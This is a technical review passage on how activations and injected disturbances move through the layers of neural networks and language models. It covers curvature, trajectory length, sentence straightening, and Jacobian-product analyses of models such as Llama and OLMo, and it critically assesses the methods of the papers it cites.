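Comparing growth rates puts these on one scale. The rate is ln(|d(l+1)|/|d(l)|) for the disturbance and ln(|h(l+1)|/|h(l)|) for the baseline. If the disturbance's rate is negative, the disturbance is shrinking in absolute terms. If its rate is near zero and the baseline's is positive, the disturbance stays about the same size and is only diluted as the baseline grows.

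Massive activations affect the cosine and the distance between two runs differently. Suppose both runs have the same value of 8,000 in one coordinate, and the rest of each activation has length 100 and points in perpendicular directions. The cosine is 0.9998, as if the runs were nearly identical, but the distance is 141 because subtraction removes the shared coordinate. A large coordinate that differs between the runs would still dominate the distance.

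It is less clear how often this spoils a comparison in practice. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) describes a method that compares each token's representation before and after an intervention. Correcting for the dominant coordinates did not noticeably change its scores, nor did replacing cosine distance with Euclidean distance or a rank correlation. The proposed reason is that the method never compares different tokens. An injection experiment with fixed text also compares each token only with itself, so the problem may be milder there than in Timkey and van Schijndel's measurements. However, a large injected vector could change the dominant coordinates themselves.

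Two paths can also differ in shape. Di Sipio and colleagues average the difference between the runs' turning angles, |θ′(l) − θ(l)|, over the layers. This average can be small even when the paths differ, because the difference is zero if one path bends 45° to the left and the other 45° to the right. They also compare the direction of the bend, using the cosine between the two runs' changes of step, s(l+1) − s(l). They measure the distance averaged over all layers too, but if a model's stream grows, this average gives most weight to the late layers, where distances tend to be larger.

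### Tokens, layers and normalization

Each token has its own path, so a single reported path per prompt is either the path of one chosen token or an average over tokens. In a model that processes text from left to right, the last token is the natural choice, because only its activation can depend on the whole text and the model uses it to predict the next word. But the last token may be a full stop in one prompt and a noun in another, and then the paths differ for reasons unrelated to the experiment.

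Pandey and colleagues average activations over tokens, which they consider more robust to position and easier to compare between prompts of different lengths. For a single-token target concept, they use the activation at that token. Movements can cancel in an average. If one token moves by (2, 0) and another by (−2, 0), their average doesn't move. Averaging also shrinks a local disturbance. Adding a vector to 5 tokens of a 100-token prompt moves the average by only a twentieth of the vector, before attention spreads the effect.

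Massive activations make averaging worse. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the token carrying the massive activation has nearly the same direction whatever the input, and its length stays stable through the middle layers. Suppose that token has length 8,000 in a 20-token prompt, and the other 19 tokens have length 40 and are perpendicular to it. The average then contains a shared part of length 400 and at most 38 from everything else, so the averages for two unrelated prompts would have a cosine of at least 0.98. Heimersheim and Turner left the first token out of their averages because its length followed a different curve, and this is good practice. In an injection experiment, it's better still to track the altered tokens and at least one later token separately instead of averaging.

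The choice of layers also changes the numbers. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) leaves the input embedding out of the path, while Pandey and colleagues start from it. Dropping the first state of the example above leaves a single straight step, with R = 1 and no turning angle. *Curved Inference II* (2026) records the stream at every half-layer. Suppose that in the full example the step from (2, 1) to (2, 3) passes through (3, 2) at the half-layer. The path length rises to 4.24 and R to 1.34, and the single angle of 45° becomes two angles of 0° and 90°. Extra points can never shorten a path, so an R from half-layers isn't comparable with one from whole layers.

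Recording activations after normalization removes the growth in length, but it also hides the difference between dilution and correction. If every activation has length one, the norm ratio is always 1 and the distance becomes √(2 − 2c), which depends only on the cosine. In the table above, the distance would fall from 0.46 to 0.05 in both cases. Dividing each layer's activations by their typical length creates the same ambiguity, so any study of recovery needs to record the raw stream. Experimenters should also check whether their software returns the final state before or after the model's last normalization. If it is after, the last step includes a change in length that no layer produced.

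### Two-dimensional pictures

Papers often draw a path by projecting it on its first two principal components, which makes it look more orderly than it is. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) that this happens even to a random walk, a path whose every step is random. Its projection on component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n) at step t of n. Since cos(2x) = 2cos²(x) − 1, the first two components trace a smooth parabola that turns halfway through the walk. Their simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the formula.

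A large share of variance in the first component does not rule out a random walk. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017) shows that this share is at least 6/π², or about 60%, for a random walk in infinitely many dimensions. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), which plots how models change over training, warns that random walks can also produce turning points in such plots. It relies on one turning point only because a separate measurement of the loss agrees with it.

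Pandey and colleagues use projections only for illustration and compute every reported number in the full space. They fit the projection once, on the input embeddings, and reuse it for all layers, so the axes mean the same thing throughout. But the picture may not show movement in directions where the input embeddings hardly vary.

### Fixing the frame of reference

The rescaling example suggests measuring displacements by what they do, not by their raw coordinates. Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference*, uses the unembedding matrix U, the model's final map to the logits. The length of a displacement x becomes

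|x|_G = √(xᵀGx) = |Ux|, with G = UᵀU.

This is the size of the change in the logits if x went straight to the output, ignoring the final normalization. Stretching a coordinate no longer affects the result, provided U changes to compensate. In the example, suppose U starts as the identity. After we multiply the second coordinate by ten, U must divide it by ten, and the turning angle is 45° again.

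Under this choice of G, a vector that one layer writes for another layer to use can have almost no length, because it may hardly affect the logits directly. A displacement that raises every logit by the same amount has positive length, even though it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. An alternative is to weight displacements by their effect on a later layer, which requires the Jacobian.

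Manson's measure of curvature also differs from the turning angle. It estimates a velocity v and an acceleration a from three neighboring states and computes

κ = √(|v|²|a|² − (v · a)²) / |v|³,

with all lengths and products taken under G. For the three states in the example, with U as the identity and layers one unit apart, κ is 0.51. If we double every coordinate, κ halves to 0.25 while the turning angle stays at 45°. So in a stream that grows with depth, κ can fall from layer to layer even if the path keeps bending by the same angle.

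Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *SemRF*, tackle a related problem. If a readout changes from layer to layer, apparent movement may come from the readout and not from the network. Their semantic reference frame consists of a set of anchor vectors, for example those for "Paris" and "Rome", and one map φ that gives any activation a score for each anchor, z(l) = φ(h(l)). Both stay fixed at every layer. The path is then a sequence of scores, and they define three measures on it:

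- motion energy, Σ |z(l+1) − z(l)|²
- curvature energy, Σ |z(l+1) − 2z(l) + z(l−1)|²
- backtracking, the total movement away from a chosen target direction.

If the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" goes 0, 3, 1, 4, the net progress is 4 and the backtracking is 2. Gu and colleagues caution that backtracking doesn't prove the detour was unnecessary.

Their guarantees rest on two conditions. First, building an activation from scores and reading it back must return almost the same scores. If E is the matrix whose columns are the anchors and B is the matrix that reads the scores, then scores c give the activation Ec, which reads back as BᵀEc, so BᵀE must be close to the identity matrix. Second, every activation on the path must lie almost entirely within the span of the anchors. Gu and colleagues prove that when both conditions hold, any other frame that is built on the same anchors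 and meets the first condition gives similar distances and steps.

The second condition is hard to meet. With ten anchors in a stream of 4,096 coordinates, a random activation has 99.9% of its length outside the span. Real activations aren't random, but a few word vectors are still unlikely to cover most of a middle layer's activation. Even a small part outside the span can matter. If an activation has length 100 and 5% of that length lies outside, the missing part is as long as a whole step of length 5 from one layer to the next. For conclusions about steps, Gu and colleagues suggest applying the same limit to each layer's update.

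A fixed frame also doesn't guarantee that a direction plays the same role at layer 5 as at the output. Fernando and Guitchounts found that individual coordinates of the residual stream vary quite continuously from layer to layer. This is some evidence that directions keep their roles, but much of that continuity would appear anyway because each layer only adds to the stream. The main text of *SemRF* is theoretical, with no experiments, so it remains open how often a real language model meets the two conditions.

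## Sending a curve of inputs through the network

A curve of inputs can consist of points on a circle, the frames of a video or the words of a sentence. The main measures are again length and bending, but here they compare the activations of neighboring inputs at one layer instead of one input's activations at neighboring layers.

### A circle in a random network

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, sent a circle through untrained networks with random weights. The circle was

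h(θ) = √(Nq) [u₀ cos θ + u₁ sin θ],

where θ runs from 0 to 2π, N is the number of units in a layer, and u₀ and u₁ are perpendicular vectors of length one. The factor √(Nq) is the radius, so the squared input to each unit averages q. These networks have no residual stream. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds biases and applies a nonlinear function φ, here tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The weights come from a normal distribution with variance σ_w²/N and the biases from one with variance σ_b².

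In wide networks like these, the squared length of an activation per unit soon settles at a value q*, often within four layers. Poole and colleagues gave the circle this radius from the start, so that any change would come from stretching and bending and not from the network adjusting the overall length. The fate of two neighboring points on the circle then depends on one number,

χ₁ = σ_w² × the average of φ′(√q* z)²,

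where φ′ is the slope of φ and z is a standard normal variable. On average, each layer multiplies the squared distance between two very close points by χ₁.

The circle shrinks toward a point when χ₁ is below 1 (the ordered regime) and stretches and tangles when χ₁ is above 1 (the chaotic regime). After ten layers, the curve is 7.6 times its original length with χ₁ = 1.5 and a third of its original length with χ₁ = 0.8. The logarithm of χ₁ corresponds to the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast nearby states separate in a chaotic system. Poole and colleagues call the chaos transient because a network has only so many layers.

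Stretching by itself doesn't make a curve more complicated. If a layer merely doubled every coordinate, the circle would be twice as long and half as sharply curved, and a trip around it would still turn through 360°. In a chaotic network, the nonlinearity also adds new bends. If κ is the curvature (one over the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at a point, rescaled to remove the effect of N), then

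κ(l)² = 3χ₂/χ₁² + κ(l−1)²/χ₁,

where χ₂ has the same form as χ₁ but uses the second derivative of φ. The second term is the old curvature, which stretching reduces, and the first is what the nonlinearity adds. So κ settles at a fixed value while the length keeps growing exponentially, and the total turning along the curve grows exponentially too. Simulations with 1,000 units per layer matched these formulas.

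Tracking two isolated inputs would have revealed much less than tracking a curve. In the chaotic regime, the correlation between two separate points settles after about 20 layers, after which the pair looks the same at every layer. Their activations have nearly fixed lengths by then, so the distance between them can't exceed twice that length. But a curve between them can keep folding, and its length has no such limit.

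### How fast the length grows

In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, the same group (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016) used length to measure expressive power, meaning how complicated a function the network can compute. They call this measure trajectory length, though their trajectory is a curve of inputs, not a path through the layers. Their reasoning is easiest to see with ReLU units, which output zero for negative totals and leave positive ones unchanged. A network of these units computes a function made of linear pieces. As the input moves along the curve, units switch on and off, and each switch starts a new piece. Raghu and colleagues counted switches in networks with hard tanh, a version of tanh made of straight segments, and found that the count rose in proportion to the curve's length.

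They also gave a lower bound on the expected length in random ReLU networks. In wide networks, each layer supposedly multiplies the length by at least about σ_w. Engineers normally start ReLU networks with σ_w² = 2 (He initialization), so the bound implies growth by a factor of at least about 1.41 per layer, or roughly a thousandfold in 20 layers.

This bound is wrong. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, traced the mistake to a 2 missing from the last step of the proof, and Raghu and colleagues confirmed it in correspondence. With the 2 restored, the guaranteed factor is about σ_w/2. The corrected bound ensures only that the curve keeps at least about a thousandth of its original length after 20 layers, so we can't use it to determine whether the curve grows.

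Hanin and colleagues calculated the expected length itself. For a ReLU network with He initialization, n₀ inputs, n_L outputs and hidden layers of widths n₁, n₂ and so on, they found

expected length / original length ≈ C √(n_L/n₀) exp(−⅝ Σ 1/nₗ),

where C is a constant close to 1. With five inputs, five outputs and 20 hidden layers of 100 units, the formula gives 0.95 × 0.88 = 0.84, so the curve gets slightly shorter. They tested each architecture on 500 random networks, and the average lengths closely followed the formula. The variance also has a limit that doesn't rise with depth, so networks with enormous growth must be rare.

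The size of the weights explains most of the disagreement. A ReLU unit has a slope of 1 for half of its inputs and 0 for the other half, so the formula from Poole and colleagues gives χ₁ = σ_w²/2. He initialization (σ_w² = 2) is therefore exactly on the boundary between order and chaos, where length neither grows nor shrinks exponentially. Doubling the weight variance to σ_w² = 4 puts the network in the chaotic regime, where length grows by a factor of 1.41 per layer and 20 layers make the curve about a thousand times as long. Ordinary ReLU networks don't start in this regime, and Hanin and colleagues object that such weights are unrealistically large for a network at the start of training.

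### What training changes

Raghu and colleagues also followed a curve through networks during training. They joined two images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a circular arc and sent the arc through a convolutional ReLU network initialized with σ_w² = 2. Before training, the arc's length didn't grow exponentially with depth, which matches what Hanin and colleagues later predicted. During training, the weights became larger in every layer, and the length came to grow exponentially with depth, except at the pooling layers and the final layer. A network trained on handwritten digits also lengthened the curve more as training went on.

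The curve's length grew roughly exponentially in the trained CIFAR-10 network but not in the untrained one, where exponential growth had been predicted. Training doesn't always have this effect. In another CIFAR-10 network, Raghu and colleagues added batch normalization layers, which rescale each unit's values using the other images in the batch, and these layers shortened the curve. Replacing them with a direct penalty on the curve's length gave similar accuracy.

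If disturbances grow through the remaining layers, damage to early layers should matter most. Raghu and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the weights of one layer at a time in a trained network. Noise of size 0.25 in the first layer lowered accuracy by 70 percentage points, while the same amount in the fifth layer lowered it by about 2. This fits the prediction but is indirect evidence, because the two layers also differ in what they compute and in the size of their weights.

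Besides making the weights larger, training can break the theory by making the layers dependent on each other. Hanin and colleagues' calculation relies on independent layers, so that the direction one layer stretches most has no special relation to the direction the next stretches most. Training adjusts all the layers together and can line these directions up.

In a linear network with two coordinates where every layer doubles the first and halves the second, a short segment along the first coordinate becomes 1,024 times as long after ten layers. If each layer also rotates its output by a quarter turn, the segment's length alternately doubles and halves, and after ten layers it is back to its original value. The weights are the same size in both networks, so a theory based only on the distribution of the weights can't distinguish them. For this reason, results on random networks don't automatically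 apply to trained ones. Poole and colleagues suggest using random networks as a null model to show how much of a trained network's behavior the architecture alone would produce.

### The shortest path between two images

We can also choose the shape of the curve inside the network and look for images that produce it. Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015), in *Geodesics of learned representations*, used this to test how an image-recognition network handles movement. If the network linearizes the movement of an object sliding to the right, its activations follow a straight line. The straightest path between the first and last activations should then correspond to images of the object at the positions in between.

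Their procedure finds this path, which they call a representational geodesic:

1. Take two images that differ by a known transformation. Fill the gap with blends of the two, so that one fades into the other in ten steps.
2. Adjust the images in between to minimize Σ |f(xₙ) − f(xₙ₋₁)|², where f(x) is the network's activation for image x. This makes the path through the activations as short as possible and spaces the images evenly along it.
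3. Many image sequences can give the same path, because the network discards some information. Choose the one with the smallest pixel changes, by repeatedly reducing those changes and then repeating step 2 to get back onto a shortest path.
4. Compare the result with the true sequence, made by applying the transformation a little at a time.

They tested the third pooling stage of VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. The two images in each pair differed by a shift of 8 pixels, a rotation of 4° or an enlargement of 10%. They chose these intermediate sizes because almost any representation passes the test when the change is tiny and fails when it is huge.

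VGG-16 failed all three tests. The middle image looked like a double exposure, with two faint copies of the scene instead of one copy halfway along. Hénaff and Simoncelli blamed max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, halving the resolution without blurring first. According to sampling theory, this creates aliasing, where fine detail turns into false coarse patterns. They replaced max pooling with a smoother operation that squares the values, blurs them over a 6 × 6 window and takes the square root. The middle images then closely matched the true ones. They expected the change to help recognition too if the network were retrained, which they suggested but did not do.

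The first two stages linearized shifts less well than the third even when their pooling windows were widened until their units covered about as much of the image as the third stage's units did. The larger area covered by each unit therefore doesn't seem to be the only reason deeper layers linearize shifts better.

The path between the two end images exposed the aliasing and suggested how to fix it, while the activations of the end images alone would have given only a distance. Such a path can also reveal that a representation ignores too much. For example, the strengths of an image's spatial frequencies stay the same when the image shifts, but also under many scrambling operations, so the shortest path passes through scrambled images. The evidence is fairly thin, consisting mostly of visual comparisons for a few images, including one sequence of five film frames. People have since interpolated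 between activations of language models too, mainly to study stable regions, which are discussed below with larger injections.

### Sentences as curves

Natural sequences, such as videos, form curves of inputs that nobody has to design. The pixels of a video follow a very curved path, which makes the next frame hard to extrapolate from the last few. If a visual system straightens that path, prediction becomes easier. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023) review this work in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*. They report that Hénaff and colleagues found such straightening in human perception and in early visual areas of macaques, but not in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Hénaff and colleagues suspected that only systems with a predictive goal would straighten the path. Language models are a natural test of this idea because they learn by predicting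 the next token.

Hosseini and Fedorenko ran 8,408 sentences through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. At each layer, they measured the angle between successive steps from one token's activation to the next, and averaged it over the sentence. On their plots, the average angle falls by roughly 10° between the first layer and the middle of the network. After that, it stays level for some sentences and rises again for others. An untrained GPT-2 XL showed no systematic change, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the fall.

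Hosseini and Fedorenko plot angles between successive steps of about 100° to 130°. Since these angles are above 90°, each step partly undoes the previous one, so even a straightened sentence zigzags. If the tokens' activations were perpendicular and equally long, the angle would be 120° rather than 90°, because each step ends at the token where the next one starts.

At angles like these, extrapolating in a straight line predicts the next activation badly. Suppose two successive steps have length 1 and an angle of 110° between them. Predicting that the first step repeats gives an error of 1.64, while predicting no movement gives an error of only 1. The model may extrapolate within some smaller set of directions, but we couldn't tell that from an angle computed over all coordinates.

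Three further experiments linked straightening to prediction:

- Across five GPT-2 models with 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters, larger models straightened sentences more. In a 12-layer model, straightening was minimal after training on 1 million words, increased up to 100 million, and was no greater at 1 billion.
- Hosseini and Fedorenko gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and had it write the next seven. From about layer 7 onward, its versions were straighter than the human ones.
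- Sentences with more surprising words had more bent curves in the middle layers. The correlation peaked around layer 20 but was only about 0.2 at most.

A weakness of the second experiment is that the model always chose its most probable token, which tends to produce repetitive text. One published example is "He is a very good player, he is a". These sentences may be straighter because they are repetitive, not because the model tends toward straight curves.

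The first token could also explain part of the main result, because it often has massive activations in the middle layers of trained models. When it does, the first step is almost entirely a move away from that token, and its angle with the second step is about 90° instead of the roughly 120° we would otherwise expect. In a 12-token sentence, this alone lowers the average of the ten angles by 3°. Comparing with the untrained network can't rule out this explanation, because training creates the massive activations.

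Later work makes it unlikely that the first token explains everything. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) related the average of the last three angles before a token to the model's uncertainty about what comes next, using only tokens after the sixth. More bending went with more uncertainty in both GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, most strongly in the middle layers. But the correlation peaked at about 0.15, so bending accounts for only about 2% of the variation in uncertainty. In Pythia, the relationship became much stronger about 0.7% of the way through training, while the curves straightened.

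In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original finding in Gemma-2-27B, a much larger model. The curves for passages of ordinary prose became straighter in layers 15–25, and shuffling the tokens reduced the effect. They then placed 36 common words at random on a 6 × 6 grid and gave the model random walks across it. After a long context, the model scored neighboring words above the others, and new five-word walks followed straighter curves than walks placed early in the context. In a harder version, each position on a hidden grid could appear as any of four related words. The curves straightened even between words that had never been adjacent in the context.

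In the same study, Hosseini and colleagues found tasks that the model learns without the curve through the answers becoming straighter. When the prompt listed countries with their capitals, the curve through the repeated template before each answer became steadily straighter, but the curve through the answers didn't change. This was true even though the study considered only prompts that the model answered correctly. With riddles, eight worked examples made the curve through the answer clearly less straight. Straightening seems to occur when the model continues a predictable sequence, and its absence is only weak evidence of whether the model can do the task.

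Averaging over a sentence can also hide where the straightening happens. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* reports that it occurs mainly at the last word, both from token to token and from layer to layer. Surprise and the size of the token-to-token step peaked at the start of the next sentence.

All of this evidence is correlational except for two experiments by King and colleagues. In the first, they took one token's activation at a middle layer, added small vectors a fifth as long as the step to the next token, and measured how bending and uncertainty changed. When the vectors lay in the plane of the last two steps, more bending reliably went with more uncertainty. They found no such relationship for random vectors or for vectors along the principal components of the activations. King and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to bending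 along its own path and robust to bending in other directions.

The null result for random vectors is less informative than it looks because, for small disturbances, only the part of the vector in that plane changes the angle. A vector of this size lying in the plane can turn the last step by up to 11°, but a random vector in GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions typically turns it within the plane by about 0.3°. The rest of the vector can still change the model's uncertainty, which would hide any effect of bending. King and colleagues reweighted their data to match the amounts of bending, but this doesn't remove the influence of the other directions.

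The positive result has another possible explanation. Increasing the angle between the last two steps also moves the current activation closer to the one two tokens back, and the model may become less certain because of that similarity alone.

In the second experiment, King and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on bending at layers 7 and 8. These models made slightly less uncertain predictions than ordinary ones on all three test sets. Models trained with the opposite penalty made more uncertain predictions on two of the three. The comparison included only sentences whose curves had changed in the intended direction under both penalties. Since the models predicted held-out text about equally well, the penalty on bending had made predictions more confident but not more accurate.

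## Small injections and what the network's derivative predicts

If an injection is small enough, we can calculate its whole path without running the disturbed network. A small change in a function's input changes the output by the slope times the change in input. A layer has thousands of inputs and outputs, so its slope is a matrix called the Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j.

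### The product of the layers' Jacobians

Each layer adds the change in its own output, f(h(l) + d(l)) − f(h(l)), to the displacement d(l) between the disturbed and baseline runs. When d(l) is very small, this change is nearly the Jacobian of f times d(l), so

d(l+1) ≈ J(l) d(l), where J(l) = I + ∂f/∂h.

The identity matrix I appears because the residual stream carries the disturbance forward unchanged, and ∂f/∂h is what the layer adds in response. Applying this layer after layer gives

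d(N) ≈ J(N−1) ⋯ J(1) J(0) d(0).

For example, suppose a network has one number per layer, and its first layer squares the input while its second halves the result. At an input of 3, the layers' slopes are 6 and 0.5, so their product, the network's derivative, is 3. Injecting 0.01 at the input should move the output by 0.03, and the actual change is 0.03005.

The product predicts the response to every small injection at that layer for that input. Doubling the injection doubles the response, reversing it reverses the response, and two injections together produce the sum of their separate responses. Trying hundreds of small random directions therefore adds no information beyond what is in the matrix. But the matrix is specific to one input. At an input of 1, the same two layers have slopes of 2 and 0.5, and the product is 1.

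In a transformer, the full Jacobian links every token's activation to every later token's. For 20 tokens with 4,096 activation values each, it has 6.7 billion entries per layer. Predicting the effect of one injection doesn't require the whole matrix, because automatic differentiation can multiply the Jacobian by a chosen vector without writing the matrix out.

Jaca and colleagues tested the linear rule in their 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They added vectors of various lengths r to a token's embedding and measured the resulting displacement in the middle layers, where it is roughly constant from layer to layer. The displacement grew as r to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, and the Jacobian product predicts a power of exactly 1. The smallest injections broke the rule because of rounding. The model computes with 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.0005 apart between 0.5 and 1. Injections can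 therefore be too small as well as too large, and testing a range of sizes shows where the response is linear.

Rounding could also matter in the text-generation experiments, which used disturbances of length 0.00025 to 0.0005. Even the longest, spread over 1,536 coordinates, changes a typical coordinate by only about 0.00001. Rounding steps are finer for smaller activations, so rounding may not affect the results, but repeating a few runs in higher precision would show whether it does.

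### Why eigenvalues and singular values can disagree

Multiplying every vector of length one by a matrix produces an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in more dimensions. The lengths of its half-axes are the matrix's singular values. The largest singular value is the maximum factor by which applying the matrix once can lengthen a disturbance.

Eigenvalues describe what happens when we apply the same matrix repeatedly. An eigenvector stays on its original line, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows or shrinks. A pair of complex eigenvalues corresponds to a rotation combined with growth or shrinkage. If every eigenvalue has magnitude less than 1, any disturbance eventually dies out, though it may grow a good deal first.

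Consider the matrix A = [[0.5, 4], [0, 0.5]], which turns (x, y) into (0.5x + 4y, 0.5y). Both eigenvalues are 0.5. The disturbance (0, 1) nevertheless takes this path:

| Applications of A | Disturbance | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (4, 0.5) | 4.03 |
| 2 | (4, 0.25) | 4.01 |
| 3 | (3, 0.125) | 3.00 |
| 4 | (2, 0.063) | 2.00 |
| 6 | (0.75, 0.016) | 0.75 |

The second coordinate halves at every step, as the eigenvalues suggest. But it also feeds into the first coordinate at four times its size, and the disturbance takes six steps to become shorter than it was at the start. The singular values, 4.06 and 0.06, show the growth immediately. The matrix is non-normal. In a normal matrix, the singular values are the sizes of the eigenvalues, so this temporary growth can't happen.

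Eigenvalues are even less reliable when each layer has its own matrix. Suppose the layer after A multiplies by the transpose of A, [[0.5, 0], [4, 0.5]]. That layer turns (4, 0.5) into (2, 16.25), which has length 16.4. The only eigenvalue of either matrix is 0.5, but alternating them makes the disturbance grow without limit.

We have to multiply the layers' whole matrices, because multiplying only their largest singular values can overestimate how much a disturbance grows. For two applications of A, the singular values give 16.5, but A can lengthen a disturbance by a factor of at most 4.02 in two steps. The disturbance that A stretches most comes out pointing in a different direction, so A stretches it less the second time.

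### The Jacobians of three language models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts computed these matrices for all of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. For each of 1,000 Wikipedia samples, they took the last token's activation at every layer and calculated the exact Jacobian of the next layer. They then averaged the 1,000 Jacobians for each layer and computed the eigenvalues of the average. They repeated the analysis on OLMo before training, a third of the way through and at the end.

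About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs. The paper interprets this as evidence that transformers move information through rotations. The argument is weak without a null model, because a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent normal random numbers has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are complex too.

Their comparison across depth is more informative. They took the 64 input directions that each layer stretches most and measured how much these overlap with the 64 output directions they map to. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. A measure of non-normality, which is 0 for a normal matrix and approaches 1 at the other extreme, fell from 0.91 to 0.47.

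They describe the early layers as rotation-dominated and the late ones as near-symmetric. The first label is a bit loose. In the early layers, they found that a disturbance along one set of directions produces a large response along another, which can happen without rotation. The matrix A above has real eigenvalues, so it rotates nothing in the usual sense, yet it scores 0.06 on the overlap (using one direction instead of 64) and 0.98 on non-normality. A pure rotation is a normal matrix and scores 0 on non-normality.

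The late layers' Jacobians are near-symmetric mostly because these layers change their input little. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity matrix to examine only what each layer adds, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every depth. The added part shrank with depth from 96% to 52% of the whole Jacobian's size. Normalization probably contributes to this decline, because it shrinks a disturbance more as the residual stream grows.

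Comparing OLMo before and after training helps separate what the model learned from what its architecture imposes. The overlap averaged 0.95 in the middle layers and 0.98 in the late ones before training, and 0.65 and 0.86 after. So the layers start out nearly symmetric, and training makes them less so, especially the early and middle ones.

#### The bottleneck

Fernando and Guitchounts then multiplied the Jacobians together and counted how many directions carry the response. Their count, the effective rank, is

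exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ²,

where the σᵢ are the singular values. Ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10. In Llama, the last layer alone had an effective rank of about 436, and the product of all 32 layers had one of 6.7. In Gemma, the product of all 42 layers had one of 5.9.

The conclusion that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end is too strong. For example, singular values of 10 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.06, yet a disturbance along the weaker direction keeps its original length. A low effective rank means that the network's output responds far more to a few directions than to the rest, but the network may still use the others.

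In OLMo, the effective rank of the full product fell roughly eightfold, from about 326 before training to 42 after. Fernando and Guitchounts describe a fall of two orders of magnitude, which is correct only if we compare the trained model's full product with a single untrained layer, whose effective rank was about 4,006. However, they kept at most 512 directions while multiplying, so 326 may be an underestimate and the true fall may be larger.

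To find the cause of the bottleneck, they split each Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a non-normal part. For the matrix A, the non-normal part is the 4 in the corner. Removing it would leave a matrix that halves everything. They removed or rescaled the non-normal part in every layer, multiplied the edited matrices and measured the effective rank again:

| Model | Non-normal part removed | As trained | Doubled |
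|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

The same edits made almost no difference in untrained OLMo. Replacing the non-normal part with random numbers of the same total size raised Llama's effective rank to 216, so the part's learned structure matters and its size doesn't explain the bottleneck. With the non-normal part removed, Llama's effective rank is 45.4, still far below the 436 of its last layer, so a good deal of the bottleneck remains. The edits were made only to matrices, and nobody ran a language model without the non-normal part, so we don't know what it contributes to the model's answers.

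Another limitation is that an average Jacobian can hide strong responses in individual texts. For example, the matrices for a quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right average to zero. The other measures of the bottleneck have the same limitation because they also use the average matrices.

A bigger limitation is that each Jacobian was computed with only one token in context. An attention head with one token to attend to must give it a weight of 1, whatever the disturbance. The analysis therefore leaves out every effect of a disturbance on where the model attends.

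In the same work, they asked which coordinates the layers amplify. They grouped coordinates whose activations rise and fall together, then compared coordinates linked to many groups with those linked to few. Before training, OLMo showed no reliable difference in any of its 32 layers. By the end of training, 24 layers amplified the widely linked coordinates more. Llama showed the same pattern in 16 layers. In Gemma, however, 13 of the 42 layers amplified these coordinates less and only 4 amplified them more. The differences are modest, with a median of about a quarter of a standard deviation in trained OLMo and half that in Llama. Even in the untrained model, the groups accounted for more of the Jacobian than random groups did in every layer, so it is worth running an untrained model as a control.

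### Which parts of a layer enlarge a disturbance

Jaca and colleagues did include the other tokens, and worked out the Jacobian of each part of a layer separately. For attention, a small change δX in the inputs has two effects:

δY = (δA) X W + A (δX) W.

Here A holds the attention weights and W the matrices that process what attention collects. The second term mixes the disturbed tokens in fixed proportions, and the first arises because the disturbance changes those proportions. The first term vanishes only when each token puts all its attention on a single token, and attention in this model was spread out enough to keep it active. This term disappears when the context holds only one token, so the Jacobians of Fernando and Guitchounts probably understate how much attention can amplify a disturbance.

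In every layer, attention and the feed-forward network each amplified some disturbances. The feed-forward network increased the average squared length of a disturbance in a random direction in all but the first few layers. This average is the trained network's counterpart of χ₁ in the random-network theory. A simple formula based only on the overall size of the weights and the average activity of the hidden units predicted it well except in the second and third layers.

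Normalization counteracts this growth. For an activation x with D coordinates, the Jacobian of the version used in this model is

(√D/|x|) (I − xxᵀ/|x|²).

The bracket removes the part of the disturbance that points along x, and the factor in front shrinks the rest as x gets longer. The residual connection then adds back the original disturbance, including the part that normalization removed.

Growth in the separate parts of a layer doesn't prove that the whole layer amplifies a disturbance. If normalization divides a disturbance by 10 and the feed-forward network then triples it, the branch contributes only 0.3 times the original. That contribution can also point against the disturbance and cancel some of it. The measurements on whole layers are better evidence, and in them the disturbance grew only in the first few layers. Jaca and colleagues found the same behavior in Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter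 model from Microsoft.

The main evidence for chaos comes from text generation. Jaca and colleagues tested how a disturbance travels between tokens by limiting attention to a window of recent tokens. With very small windows, the disturbed and undisturbed texts diverged almost at once. With medium windows they never diverged, because the model had generated enough identical tokens to fill the window and the disturbed prompt was no longer in it. With large windows the texts diverged again, but later.

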